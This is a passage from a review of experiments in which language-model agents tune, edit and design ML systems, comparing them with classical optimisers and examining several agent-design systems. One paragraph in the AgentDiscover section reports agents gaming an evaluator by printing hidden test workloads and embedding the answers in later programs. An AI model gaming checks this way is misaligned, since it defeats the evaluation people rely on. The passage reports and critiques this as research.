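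The table gives the average best score and the share of runs that crashed because they ran out of memory. SMAC is a classical method that predicts scores with decision trees, LLAMBO uses a language model to predict them, and Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model.

| Method | Language model | Bits per byte | Out of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPE | None | 0.9768 | 11% |
| SMAC | None | 0.9778 | 36% |
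| CMA-ES | None | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Random search | None | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Agent proposes settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Agent edits code | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9910 | 19% |
| Agent edits code | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent edits code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 3% |
| Agent edits code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9766 | 13% |
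| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| Centaur | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 | 20% |
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

When every method could change only the 14 settings, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES clearly did best. TPE improved the starting score by about 0.014, while the agent that proposed settings improved it by less than 0.001 and did worse than random search.

Ferreira and colleagues emphasise crashes that occur when a network or batch is too large for the card's memory. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid such settings, but LLAMBO crashed almost as often as random search, even though its history included the earlier crashes. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that small and mid-sized language models struggle to track the state of an optimisation, meaning what hundreds of trials together imply about where to look next. Qwen's reasoning mode was switched off, which may have made this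 harder. A second version of LLAMBO crashed even more often, in 61% of runs, but the model couldn't use the failed runs when making predictions, so this result is poor evidence that it fails to learn from crashes.

Each crashed run took less than 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 full runs per 24 hours, compared with about 280 for TPE. A high crash rate is therefore mostly a sign that a method isn't learning from its results, and explains only a small part of a bad score. The agent that proposed settings almost never caused a crash, but it failed because it was too cautious. Its typical step was about a seventh as large as TPE's, and it stayed close to its starting point.

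### Letting the agent edit the code

Agents did much better when they could rewrite the script, if the model was good enough. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing, while the 27-billion-parameter one reached 0.9814 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two cheaper Gemini models did no better than the larger Qwen model. About nine in ten of the scripts written by one of the cheaper models failed.

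Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it, even with frontier models. For Opus 4.6, however, their data don't establish that a gap remains. Its average trails TPE's by 0.0002, while the standard error of that difference, with three runs each, is about 0.0019. Its average is also better than those of SMAC and CMA-ES, so the result can fairly be read as a tie with the best classical methods.

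An agent that edits code can make improvements outside the 14 settings. Opus may therefore have tied with TPE by searching a better space, while using its results less well.

### Why a very small model was enough for Centaur

In Centaur, CMA-ES runs the search and a language model intervenes in 30% of trials. In those trials, the model receives CMA-ES's proposal, its current search distribution (centre, step size and shape), the five best results and the last 20 trials. The model can keep the proposal but nearly always replaces it. CMA-ES then learns from the result, whichever proposal was used.

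With this arrangement, the 0.8-billion-parameter model, previously useless, matched TPE. It no longer had to keep track of the search and only had to correct one proposal at a time. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61. The language model changed it to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware, and also chose a way of reading the text that needs less memory. The trial set a new best score. CMA-ES treats 61 and 64 as almost the same number, and it would need many trials to find any advantage of powers of two.

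Centaur's lead is less secure than the ranking suggests. With the Qwen models it beats TPE by 0.0005 at most, well within the noise. With Opus 4.6 it leads by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues broke down, the language model made 32% of the proposals but only 25% of those that set a new best score.

The language model's suggestions may have helped mainly by making CMA-ES more consistent. CMA-ES alone had both the best single run of any method without a frontier model (0.9741) and a mediocre one (0.9829). With the larger Qwen model, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.0036 to 0.0005. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to the model's knowledge, but they did not test replacing its suggestions with random changes or simple rounding. They also varied how often the model intervened. When it made 80% of the proposals, the score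 was worse than with CMA-ES alone, at 0.9849 for the small model and 0.9902 for the larger one.

### A genetic algorithm that won on the wrong measure

A classical algorithm can also win a comparison by exploiting the score. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes. A code protects k logical qubits, the units of quantum information, by spreading them over more physical ones. Its distance is the smallest number of errors that can alter the information undetected. A code with distance 2 can detect a single error but can't correct it.

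To see what the language models contributed, one study replaced them with a genetic algorithm that made random changes to the same kind of program. Each search's score was the sum of the highest k it found on each of eight grids. The genetic algorithm averaged 1,037 after 14,000 evaluations, while the best language-model searches reached 704, one of them after 213,000 evaluations. But the genetic algorithm's codes all had a distance of 2 or less, whereas the language-model searches also found codes with a distance of 12.

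Cruz-Benito and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison. The genetic algorithm received no feedback about distance, while the language models received distance estimates that were up to 12 times too high. The budgets were also unequal.

The language models also had a better start than the comparison suggests, because the hand-written program they began with already contained the pattern behind the distance-12 codes of the first three searches. In the first search, the idea that raised the score most was the model's own, but it led to codes with a distance of at most 4. Both kinds of search drifted towards useless codes when the score rewarded them, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a language model's knowledge protects it from a bad measure.

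### Did 10,469 experiments go beyond tuning?

Classical optimisers are built to choose numbers within given ranges. Agents would add something different if they could choose what kind of model to train. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents built on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 10,469 experiments they ran over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Each experiment combined a feature extractor (a pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers), an encoder that processes the sequence of frames, and various training choices. There were 108,000 possible combinations, not counting settings that vary continuously.

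Li's main evidence is an analysis of variance. In the 838 experiments suitable for this analysis, the choice of extractor and encoder explained 94% of the variation in scores. This result describes the task, and it would hold even if every experiment had been chosen at random. In Li's own check on a second collision dataset, which used 31 random configurations and no agents, extractor and encoder still explained 75% of the variation.

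The 94% also falls to 50% when each combination contributes the same number of experiments. Most of the effect comes from choosing V-JEPA 2, the only one of the six extractors trained on video rather than still images. Random search would pick it one time in six. The agents spent the first ten days on image-based extractors.

The comparison with classical optimisers is inconclusive. TPE and one version of random search trained no models and only chose the order in which to look up results the agents had produced. Another version of random search trained 172 new models. After 50 experiments, its best average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.965, compared with 0.985 for the agents. However, Li starts counting the agents' experiments at the last bug fix, after they had run more than 7,000, while random search started from nothing. Both scores are also higher than 0.9245, which Li reports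 as the project's best result, so it is unclear how the figures relate.

Li describes the agents' progress with a power law, in which the best score after N experiments is

a − b × N^(−c)

Here a is the score that the search approaches and b sets the size of the initial gap. For the agents, the exponent c was 0.11, so halving the remaining gap would take 2^(1/0.11), or about 550, times as many experiments. For the new random runs, c was 0.77, so it would take about 2.5 times as many, though their curve approaches a lower score. Li interprets the agents' low exponent as a consequence of broad exploration. It could equally mean that the agents had made the one important choice before the count began and had little left to gain.

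Li's measures of diversity have a similar weakness. Entropy is high when experiments are spread evenly over many combinations. It rose, fell as the agents settled on V-JEPA 2, and then rose again, but the prompts required the agents to diversify, so the second rise may reflect the instructions. Li also measured the difference between the two agents' choices, which shrank as both settled on V-JEPA 2.

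In about 9,000 of the experiments, software faults also silently changed the configuration the agents had requested, for instance by ignoring their choice of loss function (the quantity that training minimises). People eventually found these faults, and as they fixed them and other bugs, the best score jumped in steps from 0.848 to 0.9245, so much of the rise came from human debugging.

A design that was not among the original options is better evidence for Li's claim. The agents proposed combining three feature extractors and produced more than 50 variants. This went beyond tuning, although the best variant ranked tenth overall and did not beat the simpler designs.

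### Changing how a model learns

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what agents change when asked to improve a training algorithm. An agent has four hours to work on one of ten research projects, such as training a model to solve box-pushing puzzles or removing most of a model's weights with little loss of quality. Its code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the result. The project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

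Six systems, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.166 across 29 configurations. Opus 5 did best with 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original algorithm. The averages are low partly because a perfect score on some tasks would require predicting text without any error.

A separate language model classified the changes in 263 submissions. In 141 of them, the agent changed only how the run went, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved version to keep. In the other 122, the agent changed how the model learned, for example through a new loss function, a new update rule or different training data. These 122 submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Chi and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't randomised and that stronger systems changed the learning method more often. Differences between the systems may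 therefore explain the gap as much as the kind of change does.

Higher reasoning effort raised the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. With the GPT-5.6 models, it also raised the typical number of evaluations within the four hours from 4 to 16, so some of the gain may have come from extra attempts.

On the puzzle task, the original method was reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, and the model solved 17% of the puzzles. The most successful agents instead generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. It then solved every test puzzle. Imitating a solver is a well-known technique, so the agents did not need to invent anything. But TPE could not have found this change, because it searched only over numerical settings, and no setting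 of the original method would have turned it into imitation.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon saw a similar difference in a working product, according to 科技行者's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026), a Chinese press account of the team's paper. They applied autoresearch to two parts of Amazon's book recommendations for twelve weeks and ran more than 220 experiments. In the system that needed more computing power, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics cards. The score was how often a customer's next purchase was among six recommended books.

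Engineers had reached 3.79% after four weeks of manual tuning. An agent that could change only settings reached 3.73%. An agent that could rewrite the whole training script reached 6.90%, but it also had one agent checking its code and another suggesting new directions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of code editing.

The agents also had trouble using past results. In the cheaper system, written notes included a warning that training for 100 passes over the data would overfit, or fit the training examples too closely, but the agent tried it at least six more times. It also made small changes to one design for five rounds without any gain beyond the noise, and it raised its score by splitting the books into so many tiny groups that the grouping was useless.

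Feedback did help at the higher level of choosing directions. In the expensive system, a Claude Opus agent suggested directions only when progress stalled. After five rounds without improvement, it concluded that the problem was how the data represented each book, and it recommended using information about which books people buy together. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% within three rounds, although a single case can't show how often such advice works.

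### Dividing the work

These studies suggest using prior knowledge to decide what to vary and a numerical method to decide by how much. A language model may have learned that solved puzzles make good training data, or that graphics cards favour batch sizes that are powers of two. But when the options are a list of numbers and the evidence is hundreds of noisy scores, an algorithm that uses every score does better than a mid-sized language model that reads them as text. Similarly, in the gene-screening experiments described earlier, statistical methods found more hits than language models did from the same data.

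The division of work between language models and classical optimisers may change as models improve. Ferreira and colleagues gave their language models no tools, but an agent that can run code can also run an optimiser. In one AI4AI-Bench submission, an agent had to average 72 versions of an image classifier. It came up with the approach and cut the time needed to test a mixture from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds, then used a standard optimiser to find the mixing weights. The result tied with the best of the other methods the agent tried.

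Agents don't always delegate this well. Some of Rowstron and Chadha's agents built overly elaborate optimisers. Ferreira and colleagues propose pairing CMA-ES with an agent that edits code, so the agent could change the search space while CMA-ES tunes within it. If that pairing clearly beat both TPE and the agent alone on the same budget, it would be stronger evidence for the division of labour than Centaur's narrow lead.

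## Agent-design systems that diagnose failures before editing

Several agent-design systems use their agents' logs to diagnose failures before editing anything. Numerical optimisers use every past score to choose their next trial, and these systems try to use their logs as fully. Their developers report large gains, which are the best evidence so far that automated agent-design systems can learn from their own results.

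An agent-design system can use those results to choose which agent to edit (informed selection) and to decide what to change (informed proposal).

### Choosing which agent to edit

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) shows its editor the log of a single failure, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but uses a different rule to choose which agent to edit. An agent's own benchmark score doesn't reliably predict how much it can improve itself, so *Huxley-Gödel Machine* proposes judging an agent by the scores of its descendants. If an agent and its descendants have together solved S tasks and failed F, HGM draws a random number for that agent from a beta distribution with parameters κ(1 + S) and κ(1 + F). It then edits the agent with the highest draw. The draws average (1 + S)/(2 + S + F), and a larger κ keeps them closer to that average.

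Suppose agent A solves 7 of 10 tasks and its children solve 11 of 40, while agent B solves 5 of 10 and its children solve 24 of 40. A has the higher score, but its draws average 19/52 (37%), compared with 30/52 (58%) for B, so HGM will usually edit B.

This rule may work because some agents really are better starting points. It may also work because it reduces noise. If an agent solves half its tasks, the standard error of its score is about 16 percentage points with 10 tasks and about 7 with 50. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so their scores also contain information about the parent.

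HGM produced better agents than earlier self-improving systems on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. But it also changed how agents are tested, running one task at a time and giving promising agents more tests. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the way HGM chooses parents.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of how the next prompt to edit is chosen. GEPA, the prompt optimiser in He's comparison of loops, keeps every prompt with the best score on at least one validation example, unless another prompt makes it redundant. It picks the next prompt to edit from these at random, favouring those that lead on many examples. The ablation changed only this rule, so that GEPA edited either the best prompt overall or one of the top four. With the model Qwen3 8B, average held-out scores on four tasks rose from 48.8 to 61.3 with GEPA's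 own rule, to 54.9 with the best prompt and to 54.0 with the top four.

GEPA's selection rule scored highest on all four tasks, though the paper reports only one score per method on each. This is evidence for informed selection, but it doesn't show whether GEPA's diagnoses help, because all three versions used them.

### Written reflection on failures

GEPA has a language model diagnose failures in writing before it edits a prompt. GEPA runs the system on a few training examples and collects the inputs, outputs and reasoning of the part whose prompt it will change. The evaluator adds a score and, where possible, an explanation, such as a compiler's error message or a list of requirements the answer failed to meet. The language model reads all this along with the current prompt, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA tests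 it on the validation set and adds it to the archive.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with other methods on six tasks, including mathematics and questions that require several searches. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, changes the model's weights using only the score. MIPROv2 optimises instructions and worked examples. TextGrad, like GEPA, uses written criticism. The table gives average scores on held-out tests.

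| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | Not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | Not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs of the system per task, while GRPO used 24,000. Most of GEPA's runs went into validation, where scores are used only for selection. On one task, GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after reflecting on six training runs.

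Such rapid progress could mean that failure logs are very informative, or that the starting prompts were very poor. One starting prompt only told the model to produce a search query from the question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA replaced it with more than a page explaining that the query should look for missing facts instead of repeating known ones. A language model could probably have written much of this advice without seeing a failure. Agrawal and colleagues compare GEPA with methods that differ from it in many ways, but not with a version of GEPA whose editor sees no logs. In He's controlled study, GEPA matched two simpler loops that also read failures.

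The logs should matter more when the model knows little about the task. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs for a recent AMD chip, and the score measured how fully they used the chip's vector units. With up to ten attempts, error messages and performance measurements, GPT-4o scored 4%. Adding passages from technical manuals raised this to 16%, and GEPA reached 31%. GEPA's feedback included manual passages chosen according to the error, so the model received knowledge it may have lacked. However, GEPA optimised its prompts on the same programs it was scored on, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the manuals from that of the diagnosis.

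### Comparing one failure with another

A single log often fits several explanations. If the bus agent gives the wrong time for a Sunday bus, the fault may lie in its search tool, its instructions or its reading of the timetable. If it also fails on a public holiday but succeeds on weekdays, it probably isn't checking the date. If a second agent answers the Sunday question correctly, the editor can look for the step that the first agent missed.

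The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) adds two kinds of comparison to HGM. Some of its edits use a single failure, some use the same agent's logs from two tasks, and others use logs from the same task by two agents on different branches of the family tree. MGM reuses logs from earlier tests, so the comparisons require no extra testing.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* gives a simple model of why this should help. Suppose a task needs several parts of the scaffold to work. The chance that an edit fixes a fault is

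p = s × (faulty parts among the suspects / all suspects)

where s is the chance that the editor repairs a faulty part once it has chosen it. If a task uses five parts and one is faulty, a single failure leaves five suspects. With s = 0.8, p is 16%. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, including the faulty one, p rises to 40%.

This argument assumes that the failures share a cause. If one part caused the first failure and a different part caused the second, the parts common to both failures may include neither. The advantage of comparative evidence is also an input to the paper's simulations, and when the researchers set it to zero, MGM did no better than HGM.

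In the main experiments, HGM and MGM both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter open model, and each had 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 68.3%, HGM's agent 73.3% and MGM's agent 78.3%, a lead of three tasks. The difference on a similar-sized subset of Polyglot was much larger:

| Version | Evidence available for edits | Polyglot |
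| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | None | 50.8% |
| HGM | One failure | 77.9% |
| MGM without comparisons across tasks | One failure, or two agents on one task | 79.7% |
| MGM without comparisons across agents | One failure, or one agent on two tasks | 74.6% |
| Full MGM | All three kinds | 93.2% |

The paper concludes that both comparisons matter, since removing either lowered the score by more than 13 points. But HGM, which has neither, scored about the same as the versions with only one. The version that only compares agents solved about one more task than HGM, and the version that only compares tasks appeared to solve two fewer. The two comparisons may help only in combination, or the full system may have had an unusually good run. MGM's developers acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

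Darzi and colleagues found that scores on Polyglot varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the same variation applied here, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. MGM's 15-point lead over HGM would then be hard to attribute to luck, but its 5-point lead on SWE-bench could easily be luck.

These scores come from the tasks used in the search. The evidence for MGM is better on held-out benchmarks. The researchers took the agents designed on Polyglot and tested them on subsets of two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. MGM's agent averaged 40.9%, nearly 12 points above the starting agent's 29.2%. HGM's agent had gained 27 points on Polyglot but averaged 28.3% on the new tasks.

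MGM differs from HGM in how it chooses tasks and parent agents, as well as in the evidence its editor reads. It tests agents more often on tasks that earlier agents failed. When it compares two agents, it edits the one that failed, or the one from the stronger lineage if both failed, so the comparison can also change which agent becomes the parent. Part of MGM's lead may therefore come from informed selection.

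### Keeping a record of faults

The system ADIAS separates diagnosis from editing and remembers its diagnoses between rounds. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ADIAS*, describe four steps:

1. Before the first round, a language model searches public information about the type of task, such as its rules and common mistakes.
2. After each round, a diagnostic agent searches the logs for recurring failures, compares failed attempts with successful ones, and reports the likely causes. It doesn't suggest any changes.
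3. A second component adds these findings to a list of issues. For each issue, the list records the evidence, the fixes tried so far, what happened, and whether the fault has gone or come back.
4. A planner chooses a few issues to work on, a parent that has made progress on them, and a plan for the edit. The edit may change up to three parts of the agent.

In TextCraft, a text game about making objects, agents kept failing because they wrote "get quartz" when the game required "get 1 quartz". ADIAS identified the faulty commands and added code to correct them. A version of ADIAS without its issue list kept returning to two high-scoring agents and rewriting their prompts, but never discovered that the number was missing.

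Each run had 10 rounds of 15 training attempts each. The system then chose the agent with the best validation score and tested it on held-out tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both designer and agent, ADIAS averaged 78.4 across five benchmarks. The next best system, DGM-Hyperagents, which can also edit its own improvement method, averaged 62.6. Jiang and colleagues tested changes to ADIAS on three of the benchmarks: customer service (τ-Bench), household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) and TextCraft.

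| Version | τ-Bench | ALFWorld | TextCraft | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ADIAS | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 88.8 |
| No initial search for information | 75.0 | 82.8 | 61.0 | 72.9 |
| No diagnostic agent | 78.1 | 63.4 | 76.0 | 72.5 |
| Diagnoses kept, but no issue list | 65.6 | 60.4 | 32.0 | 52.7 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 71.9 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 73.8 |
| Latest agent is always the parent | 62.5 | 41.0 | 60.0 | 54.5 |

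Removing the diagnostic agent lowered the average by 16.3 points, which supports the case for informed proposals. The loss was 30.6 points on ALFWorld but only 3.2 on τ-Bench, a difference of one task out of 32.

Removing the initial search for information lowered the average score by almost as much, 15.9 points. The prior knowledge this search supplies explains much of ADIAS's lead over competing systems. DGM-Hyperagents averaged 68.3 on these three benchmarks, so the full version of ADIAS led it by 20.5 points and the version without the initial search by only 4.6.

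The versions in the last two rows kept the diagnoses and the issue list but chose the parent by a fixed rule, so they show the effect of removing informed selection. Always editing the best agent lowered performance by 15.0 points. The best agent is hard to identify with only 15 validation tasks, as on ALFWorld and TextCraft. If an agent solves 60% of them, its score has a standard error of about 13 points, so choosing a parent by its record on a particular fault may be safer than choosing the top scorer.

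Diagnoses also seem to need an issue list to be useful. The version that kept its diagnoses but replaced the issue list with a raw archive scored 52.7, compared with 72.5 for the version with no diagnostic agent.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the full design process only on ALFWorld. They ran each complete system three times but did not repeat the ablations, which are weakened versions of ADIAS. ADIAS averaged 93.3 with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Meta-Harness, an earlier system that works from a raw archive, had a standard deviation of 19.2. If the ablations vary as much as Meta-Harness, even a 30-point gap from a single run is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues also did not measure how often the diagnoses were correct.

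### Guided and unguided copies of the same run

Comparing two copies of the same run reduces this problem. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test advice about how to search. Its search agent, a coding agent, looks for better programs, decides which past attempts to read, and stores its ideas and results in a database. After each session, a meta-agent reads the transcripts, compares the search agent's reasoning with the scores that followed, and writes down which ways of thinking worked. The meta-agent can't see the programs or the evaluator, and its instructions forbid it to recommend particular solutions. The next search agent starts with this advice and no memory of the earlier conversation.

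The researchers ran the search five times without a meta-agent, on the task of scheduling database transactions. They copied each run after its first, second and third rounds and gave each copy one set of advice. The copy and the original then continued for two more rounds of up to ten programs each. Across the 15 comparisons:

| Result after the copy | With advice | Without advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
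| Beat the previous best within two programs | 73% | 33% |
| Beat the previous best within ten programs | 87% | 53% |
| Median score of all new programs | 0.832 | 0.801 |

The median covers every new program, including those that selection would discard, so its rise is direct evidence of better proposals. By the end, the guided copy's best score was better in 10 of the 15 comparisons, tied in 2 and worse in 3. If advice made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur about 9% of the time, assuming independent comparisons. But three comparisons share each original run, so the evidence is weaker than 15 independent comparisons would provide.

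The advice also came from a stronger model than the one running the search, Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper names the meta-agent's model as Claude Opus 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another. A stronger model might have given equally useful advice without reading the transcripts. The comparison held the number of programs equal but not the cost, since only the guided copies needed a meta-agent.

AgentDiscover also reports results for the whole system with newer models. On a task to speed up a program for a simulated processor, it used Claude Opus 5 to reach 1,016 processor cycles for $25. The best of four rival systems reached only 1,098 cycles and spent $118. AgentDiscover's programs would also have won seven past programming contests. But each result comes from one run, and the search agent can test ideas privately before submitting a program, so these results don't show whether the gains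 come from informed decisions or additional trials.

One form of cheating is unusually clear evidence that the agents used feedback. In a task about balancing workloads, the evaluator returned anything a program printed. Some programs printed the hidden workloads they were tested on, and later programs contained the answers. This raised the score from 0.153, the best result without cheating, to 0.201. Farahbakhsh and colleagues closed the loophole and excluded such results.

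### Irrelevant diagnoses as a control

Removing a diagnosis takes away its content, but also a long passage of text, any general advice in it, and a prompt for the editor to think about faults before writing code. Without its diagnostic agent, ADIAS used 64% fewer tokens for design on τ-Bench and 29% fewer on ALFWorld. Jiang and colleagues point out that other weakened versions used at least as many tokens as the full system and still did worse. This is good evidence against the idea that any extra computation would help, but those versions also handled the issue list or the parents differently.

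A fairer control would replace each diagnosis with an irrelevant one of the same length and format. Suppose ADIAS scored 85 with irrelevant diagnoses. The content of the real diagnoses would then account for only 3.8 of the 16.3 points, and the rest would come from having a diagnosis of any kind. Irrelevant diagnoses could do harm, as with falsified feedback, so the experiment still needs a version with no diagnosis.

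An irrelevant diagnosis from another benchmark would control for length and format. One written about a different agent on the same benchmark would also control for general knowledge of the task, but it might still be useful. In He's study of the shop agent, another failure of the same type helped as much as the target failure.

None of the ablations described here used such a control. *Mendel Gödel Machine* comes closest to matching length, because its three kinds of edit use similar numbers of tokens, but it never gives the editor an unrelated second log. AgentDiscover's copied runs control for the starting point but not for the content of the advice. GEPA's ablation changes only the choice of parent. The control isn't relevant to HGM, whose innovation is the choice of parent.

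Even with a good control, adding up the losses from separate ablations can't explain a system's gain. Removing comparisons across tasks from MGM lowered its score by 13.5 points, and removing comparisons across agents lowered it by 18.6, a total of 32.1. But HGM, which makes neither comparison, scored only 15.3 points below the full system.

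## What the logs of research agents show about how they choose experiments

The systems in the previous section read logs to find out why an agent failed. People can also read them to learn how a research agent chooses its experiments. A log records, in order, what the agent wrote, which commands it ran and what results it got. From this, a reader can check whether the agent stated a hypothesis before testing it, whether the result changed its next step, and how much its experiments differed from one another.

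Suppose a research agent trying to improve the bus agent writes that Sunday questions fail because the search tool is broken. It replaces the tool, but the Sunday score stays the same. The agent probably used this result if it then looks for another cause, but not if it replaces the tool again and gives the same explanation.

### How often agents ignored their results

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for such patterns in eight scientific domains. Their agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model gpt-oss-120b, and completed more than 25,000 runs. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a simulated solution. It did this by adding reagents to a limited amount of sample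 and watching for colours and solids.

The researchers then coded a sample of the logs in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the messages. The labels included hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement (an interpretation of a result) and commitment (settling on an answer without enough support).
2. Claude linked the labelled messages, for instance where evidence contradicted a hypothesis or a new hypothesis replaced an old one. It had to support every label and link with a quotation.
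3. The researchers searched the resulting networks for patterns, such as a result that the agent never used.

On 25 logs, Claude's labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time.

The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the coded runs, and in 53% they stated a hypothesis without testing it. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of runs and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%.

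The paper's appendix gives different figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both ignored evidence in 88% of runs there, and they revised a refuted belief in 4% and 1% respectively. If the three models contributed equally to the sample, gpt-oss-120b would have to have revised refuted beliefs in about 73% of its runs for both sets of figures to be right. That is hard to believe, since the paper describes the models as reasoning in similar ways.

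Even the lower figure, 68%, can make agents seem to ignore more evidence than they do, because it is the share of runs in which an agent ignored at least one result, not the share of results ignored. An agent that overlooked a random 5% of its results would miss at least one in 68% of runs with 22 results each (1 − 0.95²²). Under the coding rules, every tool output also counts as evidence, even a message that a file conversion worked. This may be why agents ignored evidence most often (82% of runs) on tasks with a known procedure, where they often have nothing to reconsider. The figure was 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses.

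Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds can't fix these habits. In their statistical model, a language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the agent writes its commands, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about more elaborate scaffolds, such as the one in ADIAS.

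### Six search strategies on the same tasks

Logs can also show how an agent moves through the space of possible programs. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, such as training an image classifier with few labels or making a model forget part of its training data. Every agent used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same software for running experiments, so the agents differed only in how they chose what to try. Each agent made three attempts at each task, with 100 steps per attempt, and in each step it ran the changed program once. FML-bench then scored the best version on a held-out test.

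Zou and colleagues measure improvement as a share of the range between the worst and best possible scores, so raising accuracy from 50% to 60% counts as 10 points. The table also includes AdaptiveSearch, an agent they designed after seeing the first results. The averages for the two groups of tasks come from their results for individual tasks.

| Agent | How it searches | All 18 tasks | 9 "dense" tasks | 9 "sparse" tasks |
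| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaptiveSearch | Edits the best version, then branches out if progress stalls | 20.8 | 34.5 | 7.1 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Explores a tree of versions and keeps a journal | 19.3 | 31.8 | 6.7 |
| Autoresearch | Always edits the best version | 19.2 | 34.9 | 3.5 |
| AIDE | Explores a tree, sometimes repairing broken versions | 17.8 | 30.0 | 5.6 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several separate populations | 15.1 | 23.9 | 6.2 |
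| The AI Scientist v1 | Lists its ideas at the start and tests each separately | 13.2 | 23.1 | 3.3 |
| AIRA | Explores a tree, balancing good and little-tried branches | 13.2 | 21.9 | 4.4 |

Autoresearch, the simplest of the original six, practically tied with the second version of The AI Scientist, an end-to-end research agent. Zou and colleagues suggest that the best strategy depends on how many improvements are available. If many small edits help, an agent can improve quickly by always editing its best version. If few help, this greedy search gets stuck because it discards any change that doesn't help at once. A broader search can keep working on a different design until it produces an improvement.

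This is a plausible explanation, but their measure of "density" doesn't count how many edits help. For each run, it is

density = Σ improvement / Σ (distance / greatest distance)

where both sums cover only the steps that beat the starting program, and distance is how far the changed code is from the original. If half as many edits succeed but their sizes and distances stay the same, the density doesn't change. The "dense" tasks are therefore those where successful edits gained a lot, which need not be those where many edits succeed. Zou and colleagues also calculated the density from the same runs that they use to test the explanation.

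The evidence from the sparse tasks comes from very few cases. The AI Scientist v2 leads autoresearch by 3.2 points on average across the nine tasks, but nearly all of that lead comes from two of them. In one of the two, recognising digits with misleading colours, The AI Scientist v2 gained 24.5 points and autoresearch gained 6.7. Autoresearch did better on three of the other seven tasks.

### Which behaviour went with better results

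Zou and colleagues also calculated twelve measures of each agent's behaviour and checked which of them went with better final scores. To compare programs, they used a model that turns code into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar numbers. "Reach" is the greatest distance between any version and the starting program. "Effective dimensions" is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. It equals 1 if all the changes lie along one direction, and 3 if they spread equally over three. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1.

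| Measure | All tasks | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score so far, averaged over the run | +0.78 | +0.83 | +0.59 |
| Step of the first improvement | −0.29 | −0.44 | +0.02 |
| Reach | +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Effective dimensions | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Distinct kinds of program per step | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

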